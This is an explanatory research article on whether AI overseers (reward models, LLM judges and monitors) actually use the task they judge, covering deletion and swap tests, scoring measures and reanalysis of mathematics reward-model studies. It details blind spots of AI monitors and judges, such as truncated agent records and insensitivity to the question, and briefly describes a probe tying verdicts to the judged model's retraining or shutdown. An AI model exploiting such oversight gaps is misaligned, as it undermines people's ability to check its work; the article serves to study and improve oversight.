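# Do AI overseers read the task they are judging?

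## What does it mean for an AI overseer to read the task?

An AI overseer is an AI system that scores, ranks, approves or flags the work of another AI system. Developers rely on overseers because language models now write far more text, code and plans than people can review. Overseers' verdicts determine which answer a user gets, which behaviour training reinforces and when somebody looks more closely at what an agent did. An overseer should judge an essay, a proof or a software patch by how well it responds to what somebody asked for. But an overseer can also judge the work without considering the request, by its fluency, layout and internal consistency, and on ordinary work the two methods often give the same verdict.

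An answer can be true and well written without answering the question. For example, a user asks what the phrase "smaller fish to fry" means, a twist on the idiom "bigger fish to fry". One answer addresses the twisted version, a little clumsily, and takes it to mean doing small, simple jobs before large ones. The other explains in smoother prose that people with bigger fish to fry have more pressing things to do, which is true but not what the user asked. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, included this pair in LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of outputs for testing AI judges. It belongs to the deliberately hard part of the set, for which they kept a candidate pair only if eight verdicts from ChatGPT-based judges failed to yield a majority for the right answer. On such pairs, then, the judges chose the wrong answer at least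 as often as the right one.

### Reward models, judges and monitors

A reward model takes a task and an output and returns a number. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues, 2026) writes it as r(x, y), where x is the task (most papers call it the prompt) and y is the output. Developers usually make a reward model by fine-tuning a language model on pairs of outputs that people have ranked, using the Bradley–Terry objective, which pushes the preferred output's score above the other's. They then use the scores to train other models or to pick the best of several outputs sampled for the same task. An outcome reward model gives one score to the whole output, while a process reward model scores each step. Step-by-step labels are expensive, as *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (2025) points out, so labels for whole outputs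 are still the norm.

An LLM judge is a general language model whose prompt describes the judging task. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the prompt usually contains instructions on how to judge, the task and two candidate outputs. A well-known template from the chat benchmark MT-Bench has the judge choose the assistant that better follows the user's instructions, give a short explanation and finish with a verdict in a fixed format. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists two other arrangements, in which the judge scores a single output on a scale or rates it against a reference answer. Researchers use the results to compare models and, increasingly, to replace human ratings in training data.

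The distinction between these two kinds has blurred. The system in *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) does a reward model's job, but much like a judge, it takes a query with exactly two responses and writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

A monitor reads another model's reasoning or actions and flags misbehaviour, so that software can block an action or a person can examine it. The task matters as context because deleting a folder can be housekeeping or sabotage depending on the instructions, and the record of the deletion may look identical either way. Designers choose how much of that record the overseer sees. The process judge in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), which grades AI research agents rather than looking for misbehaviour, receives the task, the benchmark's reference answer, a condensed record of the agent's tool calls and the final answer. It sees only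 the first 1,200 characters of each message and tool output. If the record is longer than 40,000 characters, it receives only the first and last 20,000, so it doesn't see what the agent did in the middle of a long run.

### Task, criteria and reference material

A judge of German legal exam answers in *BenGER* (2026) receives the full set of inputs: the task, a reference solution and the candidate's solution, always in that order, along with a rubric of ten dimensions that range from the correctness of the result to the terminology. The rubric is part of the criteria, which include any instructions to the overseer on how to judge, such as a safety policy. The reference solution is one kind of reference material, as is a source document or a note explaining an unfamiliar word.

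An overseer can neglect one of these inputs while making good use of the rest. *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (Šindelář and Bojar, 2025) reports on judges that had to score answers strictly against a given text. In one item, the text was about the election committee of the Czech Pirate Party, and the question, deliberately unrelated, asked how genetically modified bacteria produce human insulin. The judge, Gemma-3-27B, took account of the question, giving 0 out of 100 to an answer about the election committee. But it ignored the text when it gave 95 to a textbook account of insulin production, none of which appeared there.

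That is a single item, but larger experiments suggest the same thing. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as judges of whether user requests were safe. Explaining slang or events too recent for the judges to know raised their F1 score, an accuracy measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, by 0.06 on average. But when the researchers changed the safety policy instead, the judges mostly kept applying the notion of safety they had learned in training.

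In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) ran a factorial experiment that added and withheld each of the judge's inputs separately. Giving the judge the source document raised the share of real errors it found by 0.322. Stating the requirements reduced false alarms the most, by 3.59 per error-free answer. Showing the question improved neither measure. This may not be a fault in the judge, since whether an answer contradicts its source rarely depends on what the user asked. But it does mean that we can't assume a finding about one input holds for another.

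Neglecting the task also differs from never having received it. In one of Kumar and colleagues' examples, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved did not allow an estimate. A judge that received only this reply found no fault with it in three runs. When the judge was also given the passages, it pointed to the price range per square foot in the first one. Nothing in the reply itself could have revealed the error, and a more capable judge does not make up for the missing source. On the same collection of answers, the most capable judge scored an F1 of 0.217 without the source, while a mid-tier judge with the source scored 0.336. The harm can grow when a system acts on such verdicts. In an instruction-following test, a model that revised its answers using feedback from a judge without access to the instructions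 went from satisfying 84% of the constraints to 70%. When the model was told to revise but given no feedback, it satisfied 87%.

An overseer may also have the wrong task in front of it. In December 2025 a Google DeepMind team ran its mathematics agent Aletheia on 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) reports that the agent's built-in verifier passed 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians could give a definite grade to 200 of them, and found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 addressed the problem Erdős had meant, while the other 50 correctly answered a different question. A few of the problem statements contained errors. More often, Aletheia did not have the database's conventions and chose the wrong one of two legitimate meanings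 for a technical term. A verifier could have compared each proof faithfully with the statement it was given and still passed all 50, so they should not all be counted as failures to read.

### Conditioning on the task

Nobody can settle by introspection whether a model has "read" something, so a behavioural definition is more useful. With the criteria and reference material fixed, the overseer is a function f(x, y) of task x and output y. It conditions on the task if its verdict on the same y changes when x changes in a way that should matter. For example, changing "smaller fish" to "bigger fish" should reverse its preference between the two answers above, but rephrasing the question politely should not affect it. If the overseer is blind to the task, f(x, y) reduces to f(y).

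Numerical scores add a complication. As Hasanaliyev and colleagues explain, preference training gives meaning only to the difference between two outputs' scores for one task, and permits any amount that depends on the task alone to be added to both. Suppose, then, that a reward model has the form

r(x, y) = f(y) + c(x).

Suppose a model scores output y on task x as r(x, y) = g(x) + f(y). Its scores change with the task, but the gap between two outputs, r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = f(y₁) − f(y₂), does not depend on x, so the model ranks them the same way for every task. A score that changes with the task is therefore weak evidence by itself that a model reads the task. For choosing between outputs, the important test is whether the gap changes with the task, and above all whether it changes sign.

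Few real overseers are likely to be at either extreme. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) splits a reward into a prompt-free part, which depends on the output alone, and a prompt-related part, so the relative size of the two can be measured. Šindelář and Bojar found that judges differed widely in how much they lowered their scores when questions and answers no longer belonged together. In one such test, GPT-4.1-nano's mean score dropped from 66 to 26, Gemma-3-27B's from 83 to 59, and Mistral-7B's only from 62 to 58. All three means should have dropped close to zero, though these are small models by current standards.

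An overseer can also take in part of a task and miss the rest. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), the coding agent Claude Code marked handwritten university exams. Two questions asked students to explain how greyscale values in computer-graphics texture maps relate to the properties of a material. In five instances across three exam papers, the agent gave credit for answers that used the right vocabulary but that the human grader thought showed only recall. The agent had evidently picked up the topic of the question but missed the word "explain".

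The question "Does the overseer read the task?" combines three claims of increasing strength. The weakest is that the model processes the task's text, which is true of nearly any system that receives it. A stronger claim is that the verdict depends on that text. The strongest is that the verdict depends on the text in the right way. A judge that marks an answer down because the question was badly spelled satisfies the second claim but not the third. For this reason, Alloula and colleagues count how often a judge's verdict flips when its input changes, then check separately whether accuracy went up. They also gave judges explanations that belonged to other requests and found that these barely affected the judges, as they should.

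The definition refers to changing the task rather than removing it. If the question is removed, an overseer may be able to infer it from the answer. For example, if the working ends with "so the train arrives at 4:15", the question was almost certainly about when the train arrives. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) reports that deleting the question changed the scores of mathematical solutions only slightly. That result is equally consistent with a model that ignores the question and one that infers it from the solution. Replacing the question with a wrong one creates a conflict between the question given and the one the answer implies. Researchers therefore use deletion tests and swap tests for different purposes, and an overseer can pass one and fail the other.

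### Why agreement with people leaves the question open

Researchers usually validate an AI overseer by comparing its verdicts with those of human raters. Capable models often agree with people about as much as people agree with each other, so it seems natural to conclude that they weigh the answer against the question, as a careful rater would.

Agreement with human raters on an ordinary test set does not show that an overseer reads the task. To build such a set, somebody collects tasks, has models attempt them and asks people to rate the attempts, so nearly every output is an attempt at its own task. Bad attempts differ from good ones mostly in their reasoning errors, false statements, rambling and missing detail, and much of this is visible in the output. If each output y also makes plain which task x it belongs to, then x = t(y) for some function t, and the correct verdict v(x, y) equals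 v(t(y), y), which depends on y alone. A task-blind overseer could then in principle agree with the raters on every item. It has to go wrong only where the same outputs appear under different tasks that call for different verdicts, and ordinary test sets hardly ever contain such items.

Zeng and colleagues tested whether AI judges notice when an output answers the wrong question. They took pairs of outputs from existing preference data and cleaned them until one output in each pair was objectively better. GPT-4 with a plain prompt chose correctly on 93.5% of these pairs. In a second group, the worse output answered a similar but different instruction. For example, one instruction asks for the surface area of a cube with side 4. The right output is just the number 96, and its rival is a well-written explanation of the general formula. GPT-4's accuracy on this group fell to 64.2%, where guessing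 would give 50%. Two reward models from the AlpacaFarm project did worse. They scored 68% and 70% on the first group but 18% and 38% on the second, so they preferred the answer to the wrong question most of the time.

These error rates don't represent everyday use, because the researchers chose pairs that could fool ChatGPT, typically took the wrong answers from better writers than the right ones, and tested judges from 2023. But no one could have predicted the 64.2% from the 93.5%. On three other test sets of the time, different models and prompts scored about the same, and only the adversarial pairs showed clear differences between them.

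The human ratings used to test overseers are also flawed. Zeng and colleagues report that annotators agreed with each other only 66% of the time in the AlpacaFarm data and 63% in MT-Bench, so an overseer could often be wrong without anyone noticing. People can also be swayed by an engaging tone, and an overseer with the same weakness will agree with them more often because of it. Tests of whether a judge follows stated criteria have a similar problem. Alloula and colleagues observe that the instructions in most tests match what a model would have learned in training anyway (clear answers are better, incitement is unsafe), so a judge that ignored them would score about as well as one that followed them. And where people cannot check the work unaided, which is the situation scalable oversight methods are meant for, there may be no reliable ratings to compare with.

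A more informative test set keeps the outputs the same and varies the task. *RMGAP* (2026) does this with groups of four responses in different styles, each matched to the prompt it suits best. In one group, a response defines armed robbery in terse legal language for a user who wants a precise definition, and another explains it in a long, chatty style for a safety workshop with teenagers. An overseer that ignored the prompt would rank the four responses the same way every time. It would put the right response first for 25% of prompts and win 50% of the head-to-head comparisons between the right response and the others. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a reward model from 2025, averaged 70% on the benchmark, and an older model in the same family averaged 65%. Both scores are above those two baselines, though each model got about a third of the cases wrong.

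## How can one test whether the task is being used?

Tests of task use apply the behavioural definition above by removing the task, replacing it with another, or changing one detail of it. For each test, the experimenter has to work out how an overseer that used the task should react, and for several of the tests this is not obvious.

The running example is the task "What is 15% of 80?" with the output "15% of 80 is 0.15 × 80, which is 12."

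### Taking the task away

In a deletion test, the overseer scores the output without the task. If the verdict does not change, the overseer can reach it for that output without the task's text. A changed score is hard to interpret without a comparison, so *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* compares removing the question with removing parts of the output. In separate runs, a reward model scored a mathematical solution without the question, without the first half of its steps, without the second half, and with only the final answer left.

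An experimenter can also delete just one part of the task. Kumar and colleagues found that feedback from a judge without the instructions made answers worse. They repeated the test with a judge that saw the user's request but not its constraints. The answers still ended up worse than they began, so seeing the request did not make up for missing the constraints.

Deleting the task leaves a gap in the input. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026), a protocol for evaluating reward models that select training data, instead replaces every task with the same generic instruction, such as "Please respond." or "Write something." Any difference between scores must then come from the outputs. The protocol tests whether outputs for the same original task still get similar scores by measuring the between-task share, the fraction of the variance in scores that lies between the original tasks rather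 than among the outputs for one task. A reverse test keeps the original tasks but gives each the same reply, a polite promise to help, so any difference between scores must come from the tasks.

### Putting another task in its place

In a random swap test, the output about percentages might appear beside a request for a poem about autumn. An overseer that gives it the same score as before has failed badly. Passing proves much less, because an overseer can notice that a sum is not a poem without reading either text closely. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski therefore add swaps that leave fewer clues. Some use the tasks nearest to the original by shared words or sentence embedding, which makes topic a poor guide. Others use tasks within 10% of the original's length, in case the overseer scores everything lower beside a long task. They also have a language model, Qwen3-8B, write three tasks for each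 original that are related to it but ask for something different.

The more closely a substitute task resembles the original, the more carefully someone has to check whether the original answer also fits it. A good answer to "How do I get wine out of a shirt?" may also be a fair answer to "How do I clean a stained tablecloth?", in which case an overseer is right to lower the score only slightly.

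A small edit to the task can avoid this problem. If 80 is changed to 90 in the running example, the output is wrong, since the answer is now 13.5, but its topic, length, style and arithmetic are unchanged. Only a comparison with the task reveals the error. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* reports a test of this type that replaces the numbers in mathematics questions with random values. Some random values, though, make a problem impossible, and some replace a number that the answer doesn't depend on. An edit also usually leaves a wrong answer wrong, so only the scores of outputs that were originally correct should fall much. An average over all outputs therefore makes the overseer look less attentive than it is.

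Paraphrasing serves as the control because it changes a task's wording but not what the task requires, so the score should stay the same. If rewording a question changes an overseer's scores as much as replacing it with a different one does, the overseer is reacting to the wording. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had Qwen3-8B write three rewordings of each task, and a second model judged that 90% of them preserved the task. For the seven reward models in this check, rewording accounted for only 1% to 5% of the variance in scores. The control is imperfect because about a tenth of the tasks, mostly long ones, had no valid paraphrase and were excluded.

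### Six measures, and how they come apart

An overseer gives output y the score r(x, y) under the original task x, and r(x′, y) when x′ replaces that task. The absolute score change is |r(x, y) − r(x′, y)|, usually averaged over many outputs. The mismatch penalty is r(x, y) − r(x′, y) for a wrong task x′, and its sign shows whether the wrong task lowered or raised the score. Because scales differ between models, researchers often express the penalty in standard deviations of the original scores.

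Other measures look at choices between outputs. The reward gap is the difference between two outputs' scores on the same task. Spearman's rank correlation compares the ranking of all of a task's outputs before and after the change, and runs from 1 (the same order) to −1 (the reverse order). Best-of-N accuracy is how often the highest-scoring of N outputs is correct. The verdict flip rate is the share of verdicts that change, such as from pass to fail or from A to B.

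These measures can give opposite results. Suppose two outputs score 3 and 1 under their own task, and 1 and −1 under a wrong one. Both scores fall by 2 points, but the overseer still prefers the first output by the same margin. If the scores instead change from 3 and 1 to 1 and 3, the average score stays the same, but the overseer now prefers the second output.

| Measure | 3 and 1 become 1 and −1 | 3 and 1 become 1 and 3 |
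|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute score change | 2 | 2 |
| Mean mismatch penalty | 2 | 0 |
| Reward gap | stays at 2 | goes from 2 to −2 |
| Rank correlation | 1 | −1 |
| Output that best-of-2 keeps | the same one | the other one |
| Flipped verdicts, with a pass mark of 0 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

The absolute change does not distinguish the two cases. The mean mismatch penalty is zero when the preference reversed, because one output's gain cancels the other's loss. Like the mean penalty, the pass/fail flip rate detects only the case where the preference stayed the same.

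In the left-hand column, the wrong task lowers both scores by 2 points. An amount c(x) that depends only on the task cancels out of the gap between two outputs, so every ranking within the task and every best-of-N choice stays the same. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski point out that decisions that pool outputs from many tasks do change. The constant matters a great deal if a developer keeps the top 30% of a whole dataset or accepts everything above a fixed score. The appropriate measure therefore depends on what the overseer is used for.

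If both outputs lose 2 points beside the wrong task, the overseer might be scoring any output lower beside that task, perhaps because the task is long or difficult. Or it might be giving a 2-point bonus to any output that is on topic. Shuffling all the tasks among the outputs separates these explanations. In a complete shuffle with one output per task, each task appears once as the right one and once as a wrong one, so the effect of the task alone, c(x), cancels out of the average penalty. If the average penalty is still positive, the overseer must be relating the output to the task in some way.

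Suppose an overseer scores outputs on style and adds a fixed bonus to any output on the right topic. It would show a large mismatch penalty, because an answer that belonged to another question would lose the bonus. But two genuine attempts at the task would both get the bonus, so the overseer would still choose between them on style. A mismatch penalty is therefore good evidence that an overseer can detect a mismatch, but poor evidence about how it ranks competing answers.

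The cancellation also fails when the substitutes come from a different source than the originals. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski checked for this with their fixed reply, which suits all tasks equally. That reply should score higher with the original task than with any of its three machine-written substitutes 25% of the time. It did for five reward models, but for two others it did so 43% and 47% of the time. For those two, part of the apparent penalty came from the substitutes themselves rather than from a mismatch between task and reply.

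A test that measures the reward gap between two outputs also needs a prediction of how the gap should change when the task is swapped. If a percentage problem is replaced with a request for a poem, two attempts at the problem become equally useless, so a good overseer's gap should shrink towards zero. The gap should change sign only if the new task suits the output that the old task did not. The matched groups in RMGAP and the pairs in LLMBar are therefore more informative on this point than random swaps.

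Best-of-N accuracy can also be insensitive because, when most of the N outputs are correct, an overseer can change its choice without changing the result. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, the model that produced the solutions was right 95.7% of the time on the school mathematics set GSM8K without any selection. Choosing the best of 16 with a reward model raised this to 96.9%. Losing that whole benefit would lower accuracy by only 1.2 points, so a partial loss would be hard to detect.

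### Three confounds

An overseer can often infer a deleted task from the output, so the result of a deletion test depends on how much the outputs restate their tasks. Step-by-step mathematical solutions restate a lot, and the output in the running example begins by repeating the question. If the output were only "12", the overseer couldn't judge it without the task. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski put the same generic instruction in front of every output, scores still clustered by original task for every overseer they tested this way.

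Removing the task can change the scores even if they stay about as clustered by task. For one reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, the between-task share fell just slightly, from 0.45 to 0.44, when the task was removed. But the tasks' mean scores before and after the change had a correlation of only 0.13, so different tasks scored highest.

Restatement affects swap tests in the opposite direction. If the task says 90 and the output says "15% of 80", an overseer can find the conflict by comparing two numbers on the page. If the output is just "12", it has to do the calculation. An overseer might lower its score only in the first case, so an experimenter who wants to know whether it uses the task to judge correctness, rather than to spot mismatched wording, should report the two kinds of output separately.

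The second confound is that an output without its task is an unfamiliar input. Reward models are trained on outputs paired with tasks, and nobody knows what score they should give an output on its own. A drop may therefore come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing information. A generic instruction in place of the task is less unfamiliar, but Modrzejewski and Radzikowski acknowledge that it may also differ from the inputs a model was trained on. A generic instruction such as "Please respond" is also a task itself, and almost any text is an acceptable reply to it.

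In four reward models, leaving out the invisible marker that ends the text cut the random-swap penalty by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations. An experimenter who formats the input slightly wrong could therefore conclude that a model barely uses the task when it does use it.

Some aspects of an output's quality don't depend on the task. An output that says 0.15 × 80 is 14 contains a mistake whatever the question was. If such mistakes account for most of the difference between good and bad attempts, even an overseer that reads the task should rank the outputs similarly after the task is deleted, so a high rank correlation isn't evidence of neglect. To detect neglect, the experimenter needs outputs that are equally sound when judged without the task but differ in whether they do what it asked.

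### The noise floor

Many LLM judges also give different verdicts when they see the same input twice, which complicates the test. Suppose a judge passes an output with probability p when it is shown with its own task and with probability q when it is shown with a swapped one. Two runs on the first input disagree at a rate of 2p(1 − p), and two runs on the second at 2q(1 − q). A run on the first input and a run on the second disagree at a rate of p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the first two rates from the third leaves (p − q)².

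A raw flip rate exaggerates the effect of the task, but subtracting the flips expected without a swap makes a moderate effect look small. For example, if the swap cuts the pass probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the flip rate is 42%. The judge would flip 33% of the time on average without a swap, so the excess is only 9 points, even though the pass probability fell by 30 points.

A better method is to average many runs and compare p with q directly. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), which covers judges of research-level mathematics, used 64 independent calls for each candidate solution before comparing the rankings under three grading prompts. But averaging does not help when a judge's scores are already too close to the top of the scale to rise much. On a scale of 1 to 10, Qwen3-235B-A22B gave scores heavily concentrated near 10. If such a judge's scores barely change when the task does,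 the scale may be the reason.

Repeating an identical prompt measures only the judge's randomness. Rewording the judge's instructions without changing their meaning gives another baseline, and swapping the task should change verdicts more often than either. The answer format has to be the same in both conditions, since a judge that chooses among five grades has more ways to change its verdict than one that answers yes or no. The candidates should also appear in the same order.

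Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, separate these influences with a method from industrial measurement, where engineers ask how much of the variation in a gauge's readings comes from the parts and how much from the gauge. For a panel of judges that choose between two answers, they model the log-odds that judge j prefers the first answer to item i under condition c:

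logit(p) = aⱼqᵢ + bⱼ + δ_c + κⱼ_c + ε.

Here qᵢ is the panel's underlying preference on the item, aⱼ is how strongly the judge follows that preference, and bⱼ is the judge's general leaning. A change in conditions, such as a swapped answer order or a stricter rubric, has an effect shared by all judges, δ_c, and an effect specific to each judge, κⱼ_c. The residual variation is ε.

The model suits changes that push every item in the same direction. A task swap should hurt one answer on some items and the other answer on others, so its effects would cancel in δ_c and look like noise in ε. Using the method on task swaps would require adding a term for the combination of item and condition.

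### Probing a closed judge

All of these tests need only inputs and verdicts, so they also work on closed judges, which outsiders can reach only through a provider's interface. The same approach can show whether a judge reacts to things it should ignore. *Context Over Content* (2026) describes an experiment in which the judged response stayed the same while one sentence of the judge's instructions changed. One version tied low scores to retraining the model that wrote the response, another tied them to shutting it down permanently, and a third tied high scores to releasing it to millions of users. A neutral version gave no consequences. A judge that looked only at the response's content would have given the same verdict each time.

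Yamamoto and Kuroki (2026), in *PRISM*, vary the criteria a judge is given. They ask for an overall score, then ask again with an instruction to give one attribute more weight than usual, and again with an instruction to give it less. In one case, GPT-5.6-sol scored a one-sentence summary of a news article about the football club Barcelona: "Barca have no plans to replace Luis Enrique". It gave the summary 6 out of 10 at first, 5 when told to put more weight on how much of the important content the summary covered, and 7 when told to put less weight on this. These changes are sensible, because the summary leaves out most of the article.

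Yamamoto and Kuroki also compared such score changes with the judge's own noise. For Jev, a judge model that returns probabilities over five score levels, the probes moved scores 2.51 times as much as simple repetition did. The ratio ranged from 1.24 for hedging to 4.14 for extractiveness (how closely a summary copies its source). When Jev scored 16 summaries in one call, their order affected its reactions to the probes. These reactions had a correlation of 0.68 between repeats in the same order, but only 0.32 between different orders. Averaging over eight orders raised the correlation to 0.78.

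Some of the change in scores did not depend on whether the instruction asked for more or less weight. Yamamoto and Kuroki included a control that told Jev to weight the attribute exactly as it normally would. Relative to that control, the "more" and "less" instructions often shifted the score in the same direction, and this shared shift was 0.89 times as large as the shift in opposite directions. An experimenter who tried only the "more" instruction would have mistaken the sum of the two shifts for sensitivity to the attribute.

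The method is meant to correct judges. Yamamoto and Kuroki fit a regression that uses a judge's reactions to predict how far its score departs from human ratings, then subtract the predicted error. On a set of short stories, this raised Jev's average rank correlation with human raters from 0.459 to 0.599. The gain shows that the reactions carry useful information about how the judge uses criteria, but the Barcelona example cannot settle whether GPT-5.6-sol compared the summary with the article. A judge told to care more about coverage would lower its score whether it had compared the two or merely noticed that the summary was eight words long. To tell these cases apart, one would have to keep the summary, swap in an article that those eight words cover completely, and run the probe again.

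## Do reward models for mathematics use the question?

Mathematics suits these tests because a program can check a final answer and nobody has to rate style. The main experiment is in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, which Yuhui Xu and colleagues at Salesforce AI Research published in February 2025. They concluded that reward models mostly assess whether a solution is internally consistent, and that people overstate how much the models rely on understanding the problem. Their results with wrong questions don't fit the claim about understanding.

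### The experiment

Xu and colleagues tested four open reward models. Two are from the Skywork-o1-Open-PRM family, have 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and score each step of a solution. The other two are from the RLHFlow project and build on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. One scores each step and the other scores the whole solution. Unlike reward models trained on human preferences, all four estimate the probability that a solution is correct. For the step-scoring models, the researchers used the last step's score as the score of the solution.

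The first tests measured how much scores changed when the input was altered. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct wrote 32 solutions to each question in four collections: the school problems of GSM8K, the harder MATH500 and OlympiadBench, and an English set of Chinese university entrance questions. The 1.5B Skywork model then scored every solution before and after each change. Besides the deletions and random numbers described above, the researchers shuffled the questions among the solutions.

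Removing the question generally changed the scores least. Shuffling had a moderate effect, and changing the numbers had the largest of the three, especially on GSM8K. Among the cuts to the solution, keeping only the final answer changed scores most. When a 7B solver wrote between 4 and 32 solutions per question, removing the question also changed their ranking less than any other change did.

### How much of the benefit of selection is lost

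In the best-of-N tests, the reward model chose one of N solutions and the researchers counted correct final answers. They averaged the results over MATH500, GSM8K, OlympiadBench and Minerva Math. The table shows results at the largest N for each reward model. Its last two columns give the loss as a share of the gain from selection.

| Solver, reward model and N | No selection | Right question | No question | Wrong question | Gain lost, no question | Gain lost, wrong question |
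|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Skywork 1.5B, N = 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 | 19% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Skywork 7B, N = 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.5 | 7% | 97% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Llama outcome model, N = 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 | 29% | 108% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Llama process model, N = 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 | 23% | 120% |

(For the 7B Skywork model with a wrong question, the paper prints an average of 64.7, which would put the loss at 90%. The four scores behind it average 64.5.)

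Xu and colleagues compare the accuracies directly and describe the 0.4-point drop in the first row as relatively minor. But selection had raised accuracy by only 2.1 points there, so even choosing at random would have lowered it by only about that much, and 0.4 points is nearly a fifth of the gain. The Llama solver gets far fewer problems right on its first attempt, so selection can help more. Its outcome reward model added 10.4 points, and deleting the question removed 3.0 of them. The raw drops differ by a factor of more than seven, but the shares of the gain that were lost, 19% and 29%, are fairly close.

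Dividing by a small gain magnifies chance variation in the shares. Deleting the question removed half of the 1.5B Skywork model's gain at N = 4 but only 11% at N = 8. On Minerva Math, it raised the 7B model's accuracy at N = 16 from 39.3 to 41.9. I would not put much weight on any single percentage, especially since the tables have no error margins.

The order of the two losses is much more consistent. In all ten of the paper's combinations of reward model and N, a wrong question reduced the gain more than no question did. Over the ten together, deleting the question removed about a quarter of the gain, and a wrong question removed slightly more than all of it.

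### What the wrong question shows

If the reward model is shown the wrong question, none of the N solutions answers it. A model that checked solutions against the question would then choose almost at random, and accuracy would fall to about the level without selection. It would therefore lose about 100% of its gain from selection, while a model that ignored the question would lose nothing. Three of the four reward models in the table had losses near 100%. The 1.5B Skywork model kept about half its gain, which suggests that it ranked solutions partly on qualities unrelated to the question.

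Both Llama reward models scored below the baseline without selection, but the wrong question may not have made them favour bad solutions. The solver wrote its N solutions at a temperature of 0.8, which adds randomness. If the baseline was the solver's single most likely answer, a random pick from the N solutions would also score a little below it.

The paper also stresses the importance of the solution's steps over that of the question. But for the Llama outcome model at N = 8, accuracy was 32.2 whether the question or the first half of the solution was removed, and 24.0 when the question was replaced with a wrong one.

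The description does not specify whether all N solutions to a problem received the same wrong question. If they did, any part of the score c(x) that depends on the question alone cancels out, and the wrong question could disrupt the ranking only if the model relates question to solution. If each solution received a different question, the ranking would also be disrupted for a model that scored everything lower beside a hard question. This is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because changing the numbers in a question moved the scores most, even though it left the topic and length almost the same.

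### Why deletion costs so little

Xu and colleagues define the ideal reward as the probability that solution y is correct given question x. Without the question, the best available estimate is an average over all the questions that y might be answering:

P(y is correct | y) = Σₓ P(x | y) · P(y is correct | x, y).

When a solution restates its problem, one question has nearly all the weight in this sum, so deleting the question would barely change even a perfect reward model's score. The other possible explanation is that the models make little use of the question, but the wrong-question results are evidence against this.

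Some errors, such as a slip in algebra, are visible in the solution alone, which also limits how much deleting the question can hurt performance. Best-of-N accuracy is a lenient measure. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) points out that solvers often reach right answers through faulty steps, and that process reward models tolerate such solutions, which inflates their best-of-N results. A model whose accuracy stays stable without the question may therefore still have become worse at checking steps.

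### Later tests

In the closest replication, *Reward Under Attack* (March 2026), Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues tested the 7B Skywork model and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model trained to locate the first wrong step. They changed either the question or the solution and recorded the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Change | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork 7B |
|---|---|---|
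| Solution reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |

For the Qwen model, the effects of changing the question followed the same order that Xu and colleagues found. For Skywork, removing the question and replacing it had the same average effect, but changing its numbers again lowered scores most. In one example, Jeff walks 3 miles to work in the solution, but his work is 8 miles away in the altered question.

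The paper's account of unrelated questions is hard to reconcile with these averages. According to the main text, Skywork reliably penalises them, with a peak at a drop of about 0.8, and Qwen mostly fails to, but Qwen's average drop is larger. Qwen's figures could fit the text if many of its scores hardly moved and some collapsed. Skywork's average of −0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.25, could not come from a model that usually lowered scores by 0.8. The paper is therefore poor evidence on which model detects unrelated questions better. Both the text and the averages show that Qwen strongly penalises changed numbers.

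Qwen is also much better than Skywork at finding errors. *GenPRM* (2025) lists average F1 scores of 73.5 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and 42.1 for the 7B Skywork model on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step. Xu and colleagues' broad claims about reward models therefore rest partly on Skywork, a weak checker that other models have since outperformed.

A related task provides a stronger test of whether a verifier compares its inputs. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) trained a 27B model to judge whether a formal translation of a problem, written for an automatic solver, means the same as the original. The model's AUROC is the probability that it scores a random correct translation above a random incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. On 950 translations, its AUROC was 0.960 with the right problem, 0.781 with no problem and 0.532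 with a wrong one. Deleting the problem therefore removed 39% of the model's margin above guessing, and substituting a wrong one removed 93%.

Singh and colleagues argue that a wrong problem could do more harm than no problem only if the verifier reads the problem and compares it with the translation. This is nearly right, but a verifier that scored the two separately and added the scores could also do worse with a wrong problem, because the problem's score would disturb the ranking. That score would disturb the ranking with the right problem too, unless it helped to predict the label, and this verifier did no better than chance from the problem alone (0.521). Adding separate scores therefore cannot explain the 0.960. The result is limited because this verifier's only job is to compare two texts, and it was trained to do that. An ordinary reward model has many other ways to tell good solutions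 from bad.

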